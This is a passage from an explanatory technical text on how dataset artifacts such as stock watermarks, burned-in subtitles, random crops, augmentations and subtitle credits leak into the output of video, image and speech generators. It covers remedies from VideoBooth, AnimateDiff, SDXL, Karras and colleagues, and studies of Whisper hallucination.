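Wu, Si and colleagues (2023) reduced this risk by changing only the end of the network. Their model, VideoBooth, takes a written prompt and a picture of a subject, such as a particular dog, and generates a video of that subject. They trained it on clips from WebVid, so its videos had the logo too.

A diffusion network converts a noisy video into features, numbers that represent what is where in each frame, and its last layer turns these into an estimate of the noise. Wu and colleagues inserted a small network of six blocks just before this last layer. The first two blocks each halve the resolution of the features, the next two process them at a quarter of the original resolution, and the last two each double the resolution. At low resolution a block takes in more of the frame, which suits a logo that is many pixels wide. Direct connections from the early blocks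 to the late ones preserve fine detail.

A final layer, Z, turns the result into a correction, which the network adds to the original features h:

h_new = h + Z(U(h))

U stands for the six blocks. All the weights in Z start at zero, so the correction is zero at first and the model works exactly as before.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned only the new module and the last layer, using clips without watermarks from a Vimeo dataset. The old model makes a predictable error on these clips because it estimates the noise as if there were a logo in the center of the frame. Correcting for the missing logo is an easy way to reduce the error, so training pushes the module to do that. A diffusion model runs the same network at every noise-removal step, so the correction applies from the start, before the logo has taken shape.

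The rest of the network is unchanged, which should protect what the model has learned about subjects and motion. The network presumably still prepares features for a logo, which the module then cancels. Wu and colleagues report that the module removes the watermark without harming the model's abilities, but they do not give the share of videos that show a logo with and without the module. They also left the module out when they compared VideoBooth with other methods, so the published scores are for the version that draws the logo.

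### AnimateDiff's removable adapter

VideoBooth's repair needs some clean video. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) did without it in *AnimateDiff* because they wanted only motion from WebVid. Hobbyists had customized Stable Diffusion to produce cartoons, oil paintings or realistic portraits. AnimateDiff adds a motion module that makes these image models generate short animations. If the module learned WebVid's logo, motion blur and compression flaws along with the motion, it would add them to every animation.

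They therefore began by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, to absorb the look of WebVid. They picked single frames at random from the clips and trained the adapter on them, while Stable Diffusion's own weights stayed fixed. The adapter sits in the attention layers, where the network combines information from different parts of the picture and from the prompt. One of the quantities that such a layer computes is the query, Q. With the adapter, it is

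Q = Wz + αABᵀz

Here z contains the layer's input features, W is Stable Diffusion's original weight matrix, and A and B are the adapter's two narrow matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and A and B have 10 columns each, the adapter adds 20,000 weights to W's million. The factor α is 1 during training. Since single frames contain no motion, the adapter can learn only how WebVid looks, including the logo and the blur.

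Next, Guo and colleagues froze the adapter too, inserted the motion module and trained only this module on video clips. With the adapter on, the network already predicts a logo in every frame, so the logo leaves little error for the motion module to correct. Most of the remaining error concerns changes from one frame to the next. The module's design probably helps as well. It compares each position only with the same position in other frames, not with neighboring positions, so it is poorly suited to drawing letters.

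To generate an animation, the user sets α to 0. The second term disappears, which leaves

Q = Wz

This is the original Stable Diffusion layer. The motion module remains in place, and the logo goes away with the adapter.

Guo and colleagues tested this by gradually lowering α from 1 to 0 and comparing the first frames of the animations. As α fell, the watermark faded and the pictures looked better overall. This is good evidence that the adapter learned the watermark, because lowering α does not change what the motion module has learned. But the evidence consists only of example pictures, with no count of how many outputs had the watermark. The test also did not include a motion module trained without an adapter, so we cannot tell how much of the watermark such a module would have learned.

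Another of their experiments suggests that a module meant for motion can also learn appearance. They fine-tuned the motion module on small sets of clips that shared a camera movement, such as a zoom. Fifty clips were enough for it to learn the movement. With only five, the quality dropped sharply, and the module seemed to learn the texture of the clips instead.

The method works only if the artifact is visible in single frames and the underlying image model does not already produce it. Switching off the adapter restores the original image model, including any artifacts of its own. AnimateDiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generated a picture of Donald Trump behind bars with a Getty logo on it for one user.

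### Subtitles in part of the data

Burned-in subtitles are part of the picture, so viewers cannot turn them off. Unlike WebVid's logo, they appear on only some clips, so developers can filter out the clips that have them. Wang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft found that many of their YouTube clips had subtitles or a channel name in a corner. They scaled the middle frame of each clip to a width of 640 pixels, ran a text detector on it, and discarded the clip if there was text within 60 pixels of an edge. On a widescreen frame, that margin covers the top and bottom sixths of the picture and a strip on each side.

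The filter removed 37% of the clips. It was designed to keep clips with text elsewhere in the frame, such as on clothes and packaging, and 73% of the remaining clips contained text. Since it checked only one frame per clip, it would have missed a subtitle that appeared a second later. After further filters for motion and visual appeal, 40 million clips remained. Before fine-tuning on these clips, the generator sometimes added meaningless text to its videos. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the text disappeared afterward, but they did not measure how often it had appeared or how much of the improvement came from the text filter.

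Subtitles became more of a nuisance when video generators began producing speech. Google introduced Veo 3, which generates video with sound, in May 2025. In July, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the model added garbled captions to clips with speech, even when users told it not to.

According to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the training clips for safety, compliance and quality, and removed near-duplicates by comparing their meaning. The card does not mention on-screen text. A quality filter might catch some subtitled clips, but a well-made interview with subtitles would probably pass. Removing duplicates does little against either subtitles or stock logos. The card lists consistency in complex scenes as a known limitation, but not subtitles. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Veo 3.1*, presents version 3.1 as the company's leading video model. Without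 a count of unwanted subtitles for either version, it is hard to say how much of the problem remains.

The subtitles are probably garbled for the same reason that the photographers' names are smeared in the Getty pictures, since subtitles' style and position stay the same from clip to clip while the words change.

The training captions may also explain why the instruction "no subtitles" has little effect. Google had its Gemini models caption the training clips at different levels of detail. If those captions often failed to mention subtitles, Veo 3 could not learn that subtitles are optional, and would treat them as a normal part of videos of people talking. Few captions would state that a clip has no subtitles, so the word "subtitles" would appear mainly in captions for clips that have them. This explanation is speculative, since Google has not published the captions.

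### How often LTX-2.3 adds subtitles

For a course project at Stanford University, a student measured the same problem in LTX-2.3, an open model with 22 billion parameters that generates video and speech together. The student wrote 1,080 prompts in which a person speaks a line in English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, in settings such as news reports, interviews, vlogs and voice-overs. Of these, 120 requested subtitles, and the other 960 either asked for none or did not mention them. The model made five clips from each prompt, starting from different random noise, so the 960 prompts in the main test produced 4,800 clips.

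A simple program checked eight frames from each clip for text near the bottom. The table shows the results for the main test.

| Clips | Subtitle rate |
|---|---|
| All | 81% |
| Prompt says "no subtitles" | 79% |
| English | 87% |
| Chinese | 83% |
| Japanese | 78% |
| Korean | 76% |
| News | 87% |
| Talking head | 87% |
| Voice-over | 73% |

The project's 81% subtitle rate is the share of frames with text, not the share of clips. By the program's count, 95% of the clips had text in at least one of their eight frames, and 64% had it in all eight.

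Half of the 960 prompts asked for no subtitles. The subtitle rate was about 79% for those prompts and 81% overall, which implies a rate of about 83% for prompts that did not mention subtitles. Asking for no subtitles therefore lowered the rate by only about 4 percentage points.

The differences between settings are consistent with the model having learned to add subtitles from the kinds of video that usually have them. News reports and clips of people talking to a camera often have captions. Voice-overs often accompany footage of something other than the speaker, where subtitles may be less common. But detector errors could also cause some of these differences.

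The subtitle detector looks for sharp changes in brightness in the bottom 30% of the frame, joins nearby ones into patches, and keeps patches of roughly the size and shape of text. A frame counts as subtitled when the patches cover more than 0.8% of that strip. At the resolution of these clips, that is about 940 pixels, or a square of roughly 31 by 31. Because the detector does not recognize letters, a patterned tie or the edge of a news desk could be enough. A news banner that belongs in the scene would also count.

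The student reports no check of the program against human judgment, so its error rate is unknown. If it wrongly found text in half of the clean frames, a true rate of 62% would appear as 81%. The student's example pictures clearly show that the model adds garbled subtitles, and it probably does so often, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

The rate is also weak evidence of how many training clips had subtitles, because guidance may have amplified it. Suppose 37% of all training clips had text near an edge, as in the YouTube collection, and 50% of clips with speech did. Guidance at w = 4 would then raise the share for speech prompts to 83%. The composition of LTX-2.3's training data is unknown, so these numbers only illustrate that a moderate association between speech and text could be enough to produce a high rate of subtitles.

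### Negative prompts in fast models

Entering "subtitles" as a negative prompt, the usual remedy, has no effect on the fast versions of LTX-2.3 that people commonly use. These versions are distilled, meaning they are trained to reach in a few steps the result that a slower model reaches in many. They run without guidance, at w = 1, where the negative estimate drops out of the guidance formula. Software can therefore skip that estimate, which halves the computation at each step and is part of the appeal of these models.

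Distillation may also make the subtitles permanent. If the slower model used guidance during distillation, the fast model learned to imitate its guided output, including any subtitles that guidance had amplified. Users of the fast model cannot undo this by changing w, so any remedy has to change either the model's weights or the finished video.

### Training the model to prefer clean clips

The Stanford project changed the model's weights through preference training, which shows a model pairs of outputs and trains it to favor the better one. This adds a term for what the developer wants, which the ordinary training objective lacks.

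The pairs came from clips the model had already made. For each prompt, the program scored all five clips by adding the share of frames with text to a quarter of the average area the text covered. The lowest-scoring clip became the preferred clip, and the highest-scoring became the rejected clip. Both showed a person speaking the same line in the same kind of setting, so the most consistent difference between preferred and rejected clips was the text.

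A pair was usable only if the preferred clip had text in at most 20% of its frames and the rejected one was clearly worse. Only 267 of the 960 prompts, or 28%, gave a usable pair. For the rest, none of the five clips was clean enough. If 5% of clips are clean and spread randomly over the prompts, a set of five contains at least one clean clip 23% of the time, which is close to the observed 28%. With 20 clips per prompt, the expected figure would rise to 64%, but the student would have had to generate four times as much video.

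The student then trained an adapter on these pairs. In each step, the program added the same noise to both clips and measured how well the model could remove it, once with the adapter on and once with it off. Let d be the error with the adapter minus the error without it. A negative d means that the adapter has made the model better at that clip. The loss, which training tries to reduce, was

loss = −log σ(−β(d_clean − d_subtitled)) + λ max(0, d_clean)

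The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls when the adapter improves the model more on the clean clip than on the subtitled one. But it can also fall when the model gets worse at both clips, as long as it gets worse faster at the subtitled one, and the model's videos then deteriorate. To prevent this, the second term adds a penalty whenever the adapter makes the model worse at the clean clip.

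The factor β sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. At β = 0.1, the model learned nothing, because the errors, averaged over a whole clip, hardly differ between the two versions of the model. At β = 3,000, it soon favored the clean clip in nearly every pair. The differences then kept growing, and the loss sometimes jumped until the second term pulled the model back.

The adapter has the same form as AnimateDiff's, but it learns to avoid the artifact instead of reproducing it, so it has to stay on during generation, when users would switch AnimateDiff's off. Since it changes the model's weights, it can work at w = 1, where negative prompts cannot.

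In the project's results, the share of frames in which the program detected text fell from 81% to 68% with a smaller adapter and to 62% with one twice the size. Both adapters used only the first term of the loss. Adding the second term brought the rate to 61%, so it did little to reduce subtitles, though it may have protected the quality of the videos.

These measurements may not be final, so the 61% is best treated as provisional. The abstract calls a full measurement with the trained adapter "the immediate next step", and the conclusion also lists it as future work, yet the table reports results for three trained versions. The project does not state how many clips these results are based on or whether the prompts were new to the model.

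The detector's flaws could distort the result in either direction. If the program really did find text in half of the clean frames, the true rate would have fallen from 62% to 22%, a much larger improvement than the table shows. But the same program selected the training pairs and scored the outcome, so the adapter may have learned to make the bottom of the picture plainer or softer, which would lower the score without removing every subtitle. The student argues that blurring a subtitle would not hide it from the program, which looks for areas of text without reading them. However, the program finds those areas by their sharp edges, which enough blur would remove.

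People could settle most of this by watching a few hundred clips generated before and after training. They could also listen to the speech, which the project never scored. The project assumes that training preserved the speech and lip movements because both clips in each pair had them.

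## Cropped heads and other traces of data preparation

Watermarks and subtitles are already in the pictures and clips that developers collect, but developers also introduce artifacts when they prepare the data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often produced images with cropped heads. When Podell and colleagues, who developed SDXL, prompted versions 1.5 and 2.1 for a propaganda poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, some of the results cut off the top of the cat's head.

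### How square crops cut off heads

Training software usually processes pictures in batches, and every picture in a batch must be the same size. Early Stable Diffusion models trained on square pictures, but most photographs are not square. The usual program resizes each picture until its shorter side fits the square, then cuts out a square at a random position along the longer side.

If a portrait photograph is 512 pixels wide and 768 tall after resizing, the program has to remove 256 rows to make it square, and it chooses at random how many to take from the top. If the hair begins 60 rows below the upper edge, removing more than 60 rows from the top cuts into the head, which happens 76% of the time. The caption still describes the whole portrait, so a model that matches its training distribution will often generate a picture that starts at the forehead when given such a caption.

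Podell and colleagues suggest random cropping as an intuitive explanation for the cropped heads. They did not test this directly by training the same model with and without random crops, but their remedy provides some indirect evidence.

### Crop labels in SDXL

During SDXL's training, the program that crops each picture also passes the network the number of pixels it cut from the top and the number it cut from the left. The software converts each number into a set of sine and cosine values, which are easier for a network to use, and adds them to the signal that indicates how noisy the picture is.

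Without this label, a model learns an average over all the crops c in the data:

p(x | prompt) = Σ p(c | prompt) × p(x | prompt, c)

With the crop label c, the model learns each p(x | prompt, c) separately, and the software can choose a value of c when it generates a picture. Podell and colleagues chose (0, 0), which means that nothing is cropped from the top or the left.

A picture labelled (0, 0) may still have been cropped. A tall photograph of a person keeps the head and loses the feet when cropped at (0, 0), and a wide photograph loses its right side. But square photographs always get the label (0, 0), while a photograph that measures 512 by 768 after resizing gets it only once in 257 times. If 10% of the pictures were square and the rest were 512 by 768, square pictures would make up about 97% of the examples labelled (0, 0). The real effect is weaker, because the network probably responds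 to (0, 0) much as it does to nearby labels such as (3, 0). SDXL also receives each picture's original height and width, and a square original size combined with (0, 0) identifies a complete picture.

To check that the model had learned the label, Podell and colleagues varied it for prompts such as an astronaut riding a pig. The pictures looked as if they had been cropped by the requested amount, which is good evidence that SDXL can separate the crop from the content. It is less clear how much the label reduced the number of cut-off heads, since they did not count them for any model. Their comparison with the older versions shows three random pictures per prompt, and SDXL's network is also three times as large, which could explain some of the difference.

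In the last stage of SDXL's training, Podell and colleagues removed most of the cropping problem by sorting the pictures into "buckets" by shape, from very tall to very wide, and training on one bucket at a time. Each picture nearly fits its bucket, so the program usually cuts off at most 64 pixels. They kept the crop labels mainly because that was easier than removing them. They acknowledge that buckets alone can solve the problem, but argue that random crops add useful variety to the training data.

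### Size labels and the data they save

Small pictures pose a similar problem. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 discarded every picture with a side shorter than 512 pixels. SDXL's first training stage used pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels, but discarding everything smaller than that would still have removed 39% of the data. Enlarging the small pictures keeps them in the training set but makes them blurry, and the model can learn the blur. The label with the original height and width lets SDXL train on enlarged pictures and still produce sharp ones when the software specifies a large original size.

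Podell and colleagues tested this label on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained three models to produce 512-by-512-pixel pictures and generated 5,000 with each. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in the table is the counterpart of FVD for still pictures, and lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier classifies the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes.

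| Training data | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only pictures with both sides at least 512 pixels | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All pictures, without size labels | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All pictures, with size labels | 36.53 | 215.34 |

The first model was trained on only 70,000 pictures, about 5% of the collection. Keeping the small pictures nearly doubled the Inception Score, and adding the labels then raised it by less than 2%. The labels mattered more for FID, which improved by 4.1 points with the additional data and by another 3.2 with the labels. Podell and colleagues attribute the unlabelled model's worse FID to blurry pictures. They did not run a similar test for the crop labels.

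Changing the size label can change a picture's content as well as its sharpness, as Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) found in *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*. They trained models at Meta with SDXL's type of label and generated pictures from the same starting noise with different size labels. The average difference was 0.33 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. The researchers suspect that the label interferes with other signals because the network adds them together. Another likely reason is that small and large pictures tend to show different things, so the label also carries information about the subject.

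Their results also conflict with the ImageNet test of SDXL's labels. At 256 by 256 pixels, a model without size labels had an FID of 3.29. A labelled model reached 3.08 when the requested sizes followed the training data, but its FID worsened to 4.48 when every request was for 512 by 512. Podell and colleagues had also requested 512 by 512 for every picture, but their FID improved. The output resolution may explain the difference. At 512 pixels, 95% of ImageNet has to be enlarged, so there is a lot of blur for the label to remove. At 256 pixels there is probably much less blur, but always requesting an unusual kind of picture would still worsen the FID. FID also compares the output with all the real pictures, including the soft ones, so a model can score worse if its pictures are too sharp.

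Berrada and colleagues reduced the unwanted changes by multiplying the size label by a weight that depends on the noise level t, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture:

weight = (1 − cos(π(1 − t)^α)) / 2

At α = 8, the weight does not reach one half until t is about 0.08, by which point the composition is settled and only fine detail remains. The average LPIPS difference fell from 0.33 to 0.04, but the FID for a constant request of 512 by 512 improved only from 4.48 to 4.12. The delay suits blur because blur affects detail, but a crop affects the composition, so crop labels act from the start.

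Applying guidance to the labels as well gave the best FID at a moderate strength of 1.375, but it required running the network a third time at each step.

### Crop labels in newer models

Some image models from 2025 still use these labels. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists original size and crop coordinates, which default to (0, 0), among the inputs of CogView4, a generator from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Lavida-O* (2025), a model that both interprets and generates pictures, has the same information written into its prompt as ordinary text, along with the picture's brightness, contrast and ratings of its attractiveness. Training randomly omits some of these entries, so users can specify as many or as few as they like.

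Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings*, crop training pictures on purpose to help their model learn local detail. The model trains on small pictures and has to generate larger ones. To counter the incomplete pictures that result from cropping, they label each crop with the positions of all four edges. This makes a request for the whole picture unambiguous, unlike SDXL's (0, 0), which gives only the top and left edges.

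*Mage-Flow* (2026) avoids the problem without crop labels by training on pictures at their original size and shape, an approach taken from *Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). It turns each picture into a sequence of small pieces and packs sequences of different lengths into one batch, so the pictures do not need the same dimensions.

The other model still trains on random crops at first, but the information that accompanies each crop always matches it. In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a separate vision-language model process each crop and used the result in place of a caption. They hid part of the crop from that model so that the generator could not just learn to copy. If the crop has no head, the accompanying information does not describe one, so the generator does not learn to associate the description of a complete portrait with a headless picture. More than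 90% of the 220 million training samples had no caption. Captions were introduced only later, when the program sorted pictures into buckets and trimmed a few pixels from their edges.

Chen and colleagues did not need size labels because they kept only pictures with more than 1024 × 1024 pixels. Podell and colleagues had considered this kind of filter too wasteful, but it is practical for a developer with enough large pictures.

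### When random changes leak into the output

Random cropping is a form of augmentation, in which developers randomly alter training pictures to get more use out of a limited collection. The theory of when such changes leak into the output comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator uses the discriminator's feedback to improve until its pictures pass as real.

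With only a few thousand real pictures, the discriminator starts to recognize them individually, and its judgments stop being useful to the generator. Augmentation, which randomly alters the pictures, makes them harder to recognize, but if developers alter only the real pictures, the generator learns to imitate the alterations. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) therefore altered the generated pictures in the same random way before showing them to the discriminator, which they compare to making it wear distorting goggles. The generator can still learn to imitate the alterations if clean pictures are not the only ones that look right through the goggles.

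Suppose all the real pictures are upright, and the program gives each picture, real or generated, one of four orientations at random: upright, on either side, or upside down. The discriminator then receives 25% of the real pictures in each orientation. It also receives 25% of the generated pictures in each orientation, whichever way up the generator draws them, so training doesn't favor a generator that draws upright pictures over one that draws everything upside down.

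Now suppose the program does this to only 80% of the pictures and leaves the other 20% alone. A quarter of the 80% end up upright by chance, so upright pictures make up 20% + 20% = 40% of the real pictures that the discriminator sees, and the other orientations 20% each. A generator that draws everything upside down now produces 40% upside down and only 20% upright, which the discriminator can detect. In general, if the program turns a share p of the pictures and the generator draws a share a in some orientation, the discriminator sees that orientation at the rate

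(1 − p)a + p/4

When p is below 1, the rates match those of the real pictures only if a is 100% for upright pictures and 0% for all others.

The general condition concerns the effect of a change on the whole distribution. Call this effect T. Training makes the altered distributions equal:

T(p_model) = T(p_data)

The model's own distribution is guaranteed to match the data's only if the change T is invertible, meaning that it never makes two different distributions look the same. The change to a single picture does not have to be reversible. Turning 90% of the pictures completely black destroys those pictures, but the rest still show the original distribution once the black ones are ignored. Rotating pictures to four equally likely orientations is not invertible, even though a single picture can be turned back, because it erases all information about which way the pictures originally faced.

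For rotations, T is invertible if the Fourier transform of the four probabilities contains no zeros. Probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% give 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, while four probabilities of 25% give 1, 0, 0 and 0. Leaving half of the pictures unchanged and turning the other half by 90 degrees also produces a zero. This does no harm with upright faces, but if the data contained all four orientations equally, the generator could draw only two of them and the random turns would supply the rest.

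In theory, the program could turn 99% of the pictures. Upright pictures would then make up 25.75% of the discriminator's input and the other orientations 24.75% each, a difference that a real discriminator can easily fail to detect. Karras and colleagues trained many GANs with different values of p to find the practical limit. When p was below about 0.85, the generated pictures were always upright. When p was near 1, the generator picked an orientation at random. In between, it sometimes started with a wrong orientation and partly corrected it later. Random color changes behaved similarly. Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely as long as p stays below 0.8.

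Karras and colleagues also showed that a generator can start producing altered pictures if it isn't penalized for them. An earlier method, balanced consistency regularization, trained the discriminator to give the same answer before and after a picture was altered. When the alterations were small shifts, the generator began to produce shifted faces. Karras and colleagues averaged 10,000 pictures from each method. The average face from the earlier method was clearly blurred, while the average from their own matched that of the real photographs.

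### Labelling every change

A diffusion model has no discriminator, so developers cannot alter its output in the same way before it is judged. The model learns directly from the altered pictures. If a program gave 80% of the training pictures a random orientation, an ideal diffusion model would draw 60% of its pictures sideways or upside down, even though the change is invertible.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues solved this with labels in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). They altered training pictures in six ways: mirroring in two directions, scaling, rotating, stretching and shifting. With each picture, the network received nine numbers that described exactly how the program had altered it, all of them zero if the picture was unaltered. To generate pictures, they set all nine to zero. Podell and colleagues later cited this work as a precedent for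 SDXL's crop labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the program mirrored half of the pictures left to right and considered each of the other five changes with a probability of 12%. By my calculation, about 28% of the pictures reached the network unaltered. An ideal model without labels would have reproduced the alterations in the other 72%. Karras and colleagues used labels and saw no trace of the alterations in the generated pictures.

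The researchers saw no trace of these changes in the generated pictures, even when the program applied them to every training picture, which is well beyond the safe limit for GANs. At that setting, the network practically never saw a picture with a rotation of exactly zero. It must have learned what upright pictures look like from slightly rotated ones, which is possible because the label describing the rotation varies smoothly. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not report a count.

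Many developers mirror half of their training pictures, since most scenes look just as natural that way, but their models then sometimes generate backward text and logos. Labeling the mirrored pictures lets a model learn from them without producing mirrored pictures itself. Berrada and colleagues point out that mirroring also makes captions wrong, because a teddy bear with a bat in its right arm now has it in its left. When they added a label for mirroring, their example pictures matched instructions about left and right better, though the overall scores hardly changed.

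Labelled augmentations improved one model's FID from 2.60 to 2.39 on portraits and from 2.29 to 1.96 on animal faces. Color changes and image filters consistently made the results worse, even when labelled.

### Artifacts without a record

Labels work well for crops and rotations because the program that makes the change also records it, but the program cannot record changes made before it received the picture. If a photographer cropped out someone's head before uploading a square portrait, SDXL's program labels the portrait (0, 0), the same as a complete picture. If someone enlarged a small picture before posting it, the size label gives the enlarged dimensions, even though the picture is blurry.

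For watermarks, a developer could use a detector's output as the label, but its errors would limit the benefit. Suppose 6% of the pictures have a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. About 0.6% of the pictures labelled clean would still have a watermark. If half of all pictures had one, as the Stability chat suggests for one dataset, the figure would be 9%. Using the same detector to filter out watermarked pictures would leave the same share of them in the remaining data. But with labels, the model can still learn from the watermarked pictures, which matters most when they make up half the data.

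Labeling an artifact also requires training examples both with and without it. Every WebVid video has the logo, so a label for it would always have the same value, and the model would never learn what videos without the logo look like. AnimateDiff's removable adapter does not have this limitation.

Above all, someone has to know that an artifact exists before anyone can label it. Nobody could have labelled the source tags on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures until researchers noticed them.

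## Subtitle credits, sign-offs and background music in speech models

Subtitlers often sign their work at the end of a file, and nothing in the file separates the signature from the dialogue. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on transcripts from the web, many of them apparently subtitles. On silent recordings, Whisper often writes a credit or a sign-off such as "Thanks for watching". It is still the most widely used open transcription model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper large-v3, compared with 568,000 for the next most downloaded open model.

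### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the program first measures the energy in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder network turns these measurements into features, and a decoder network uses them to write the transcript.

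The decoder is a language model that also receives the encoder's features. It starts with tokens for the language and the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. It then writes the text one token at a time and finishes with a token that ends the transcript. It is trained to produce a no-speech token for a window without speech. The decoder can also receive the text of the previous window, which helps with ambiguous words but makes repeated lines more likely.

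The audio features largely determine each token when someone speaks clearly, but when the features contain little usable information, the decoder can only output text that usually appeared in training transcripts of similar sound.

### Why silence goes with credits

To train Whisper, Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, cut it into 30-second segments, and paired each segment with the text that fell within it. The last segment of a video may contain only music, applause or silence while its subtitles show a credit. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* (2025) quotes this explanation from a Whisper user on GitHub. OpenAI released the model without its training data, so outsiders cannot count such pairs, but the explanation fits the model's output well.

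OpenAI's filters targeted other problems. They removed transcripts that looked machine-made, for example because they were all in capitals or had no commas. This probably increased the share of files with credits, since speech recognition programs don't add them. The filters also removed near-duplicate transcripts, but this doesn't catch otherwise different transcripts that share a credit, just as removing near-duplicate images doesn't catch different images that share a logo.

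Whisper's developers did notice a related artifact. Many training transcripts name whoever is talking, so early versions of the model added speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. The developers stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without such names. This might have worked for credits too, although transcripts without credits would have been harder to find, because credits come in many wordings and dozens of languages.

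The language token works much like a prompt, so the most common line differs by language. In Arabic, users found that complete silence produced "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, it produced a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017, though another user got "Vielen Dank" ("many thanks"). Healy repeats a report of Romanian transcripts that end with a request to like and subscribe. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours of training audio, so one prolific translator or broadcaster could easily supply the most common line.

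A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, lists Italian and French credits for the volunteers of Amara, a subtitling service. One user's transcript contained an Italian credit for "QTSS" 288 times. The first three copies are exactly 30 seconds apart, the length of Whisper's window. If the rest were spaced the same way, the credit appeared in every window for almost two and a half hours.

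Speech that the model cannot transcribe can have the same effect. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that Whisper's first large version transcribed about 20 minutes of a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast in Amharic as English requests to subscribe to "my channel". Large-v3 produced similar lines. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 made more character errors in Amharic than there were characters to transcribe. Whisper's decoder may get little more information from Amharic speech than from silence.

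### From a common line to a near certainty

A small example with invented numbers shows how a line that accompanies a minority of silent segments can become the standard output. If all the silent segments sound the same, the sound gives the model no way to tell them apart, and the best it can do is

p(text | silence) = silent segments with that text ÷ all silent segments

Suppose a speech model's training data contains 1,000 silent segments, of which 800 have no text, 100 have "Thanks for watching", 60 have a particular subtitler's credit, and 40 have lines that occur only once. A model that matched this distribution would output no text for 80% of silent segments.

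But Radford and colleagues used only some of the segments without speech. They do not say how many they used or how they identified them. If they looked for segments with no text, a silent segment with a credit counted as speech and stayed in the data. The third column of the table assumes that they kept one in ten of the segments without text.

| Text | All segments | After thinning | Output if the likeliest line always wins |
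|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 29% | 0% |
| "Thanks for watching" | 10% | 36% | 100% |
| Subtitler's credit | 6% | 21% | 0% |
| 40 other lines | 4% | 14% | 0% |

The last step comes from the way Whisper chooses its words. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the choice:

p_T(text) ∝ p(text)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model would write "Thanks for watching" on 36% of silent recordings. A temperature of 0.2 raises each option's probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which increases the share to 71%. Whisper starts at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely option, so the share is 100%. A low temperature turns a moderate tendency into a near certainty, as guidance does in image generators, but guidance amplifies what the prompt makes more common rather than whatever is already most common.

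The example treats each line as a single choice. Whisper generates text one token at a time, so the probabilities of lines that begin with the same word add together at the first step. This favors common openings such as "Thank".

Whisper's software retries decoding at a higher temperature when the average log-probability per token is below −1. A stock phrase passes this test easily because its later tokens are almost certain once it has begun. In the example, the first token of "Thanks for watching" has a log-probability of about −1.03, but the average over five tokens is about −0.2. The same threshold weakens the check for silence. Radford and colleagues found the no-speech token unreliable by itself, so the software skips a window only if that token has a probability above 0.6 and the text's average log-probability is below −1. A fluent credit would therefore stay in the transcript even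 when the no-speech token is very likely.

### How often Whisper writes over silence

Zolkepli ran large-v3 on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli used the most likely token at each step and never retried at a higher temperature.

| Recording | Clips | Output contains words | Any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
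| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

"Any output" includes a lone full stop, which is harmless in most transcripts. The difference between the two columns partly explains why published rates differ. The figure for room tone is based on 26 of 42 clips, and some of the music may contain singing.

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted how often Whisper large-v3 produced any text for 8,732 clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. The model produced text for 99.97% of them. For 55.2% of the clips the text was just "so", and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. Although credits and sign-offs are the most recognizable invented text, they are therefore far from the most common on this kind of noise.

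Conformer-CTC, an older type of recognizer, produced text for only 13.52% of the same clips. It labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, and has no decoder that continues a sentence. This supports the idea that Whisper's decoder is largely responsible, although the two models also had different training data.

The largest public list of Whisper's hallucinations, or invented text, comes from Barański and colleagues, who ran the model on audio without speech in 2025. According to Zolkepli, the list has 30,407 phrases, from which Barański's group selected 294 as a "Bag of Hallucinations". Zolkepli merged the list with other public collections and considered 39,476 phrases for further use. About 90% of these had turned up only once. Whisper thus repeats a small set of phrases often and produces a great many others rarely, including garbled fragments about things like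 a car's mileage.

### Invented violence and learned sign-offs

In *Careless Whisper*, the best-known study of text invented by Whisper, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short segments of speech from American interviews to OpenAI's transcription service in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others.

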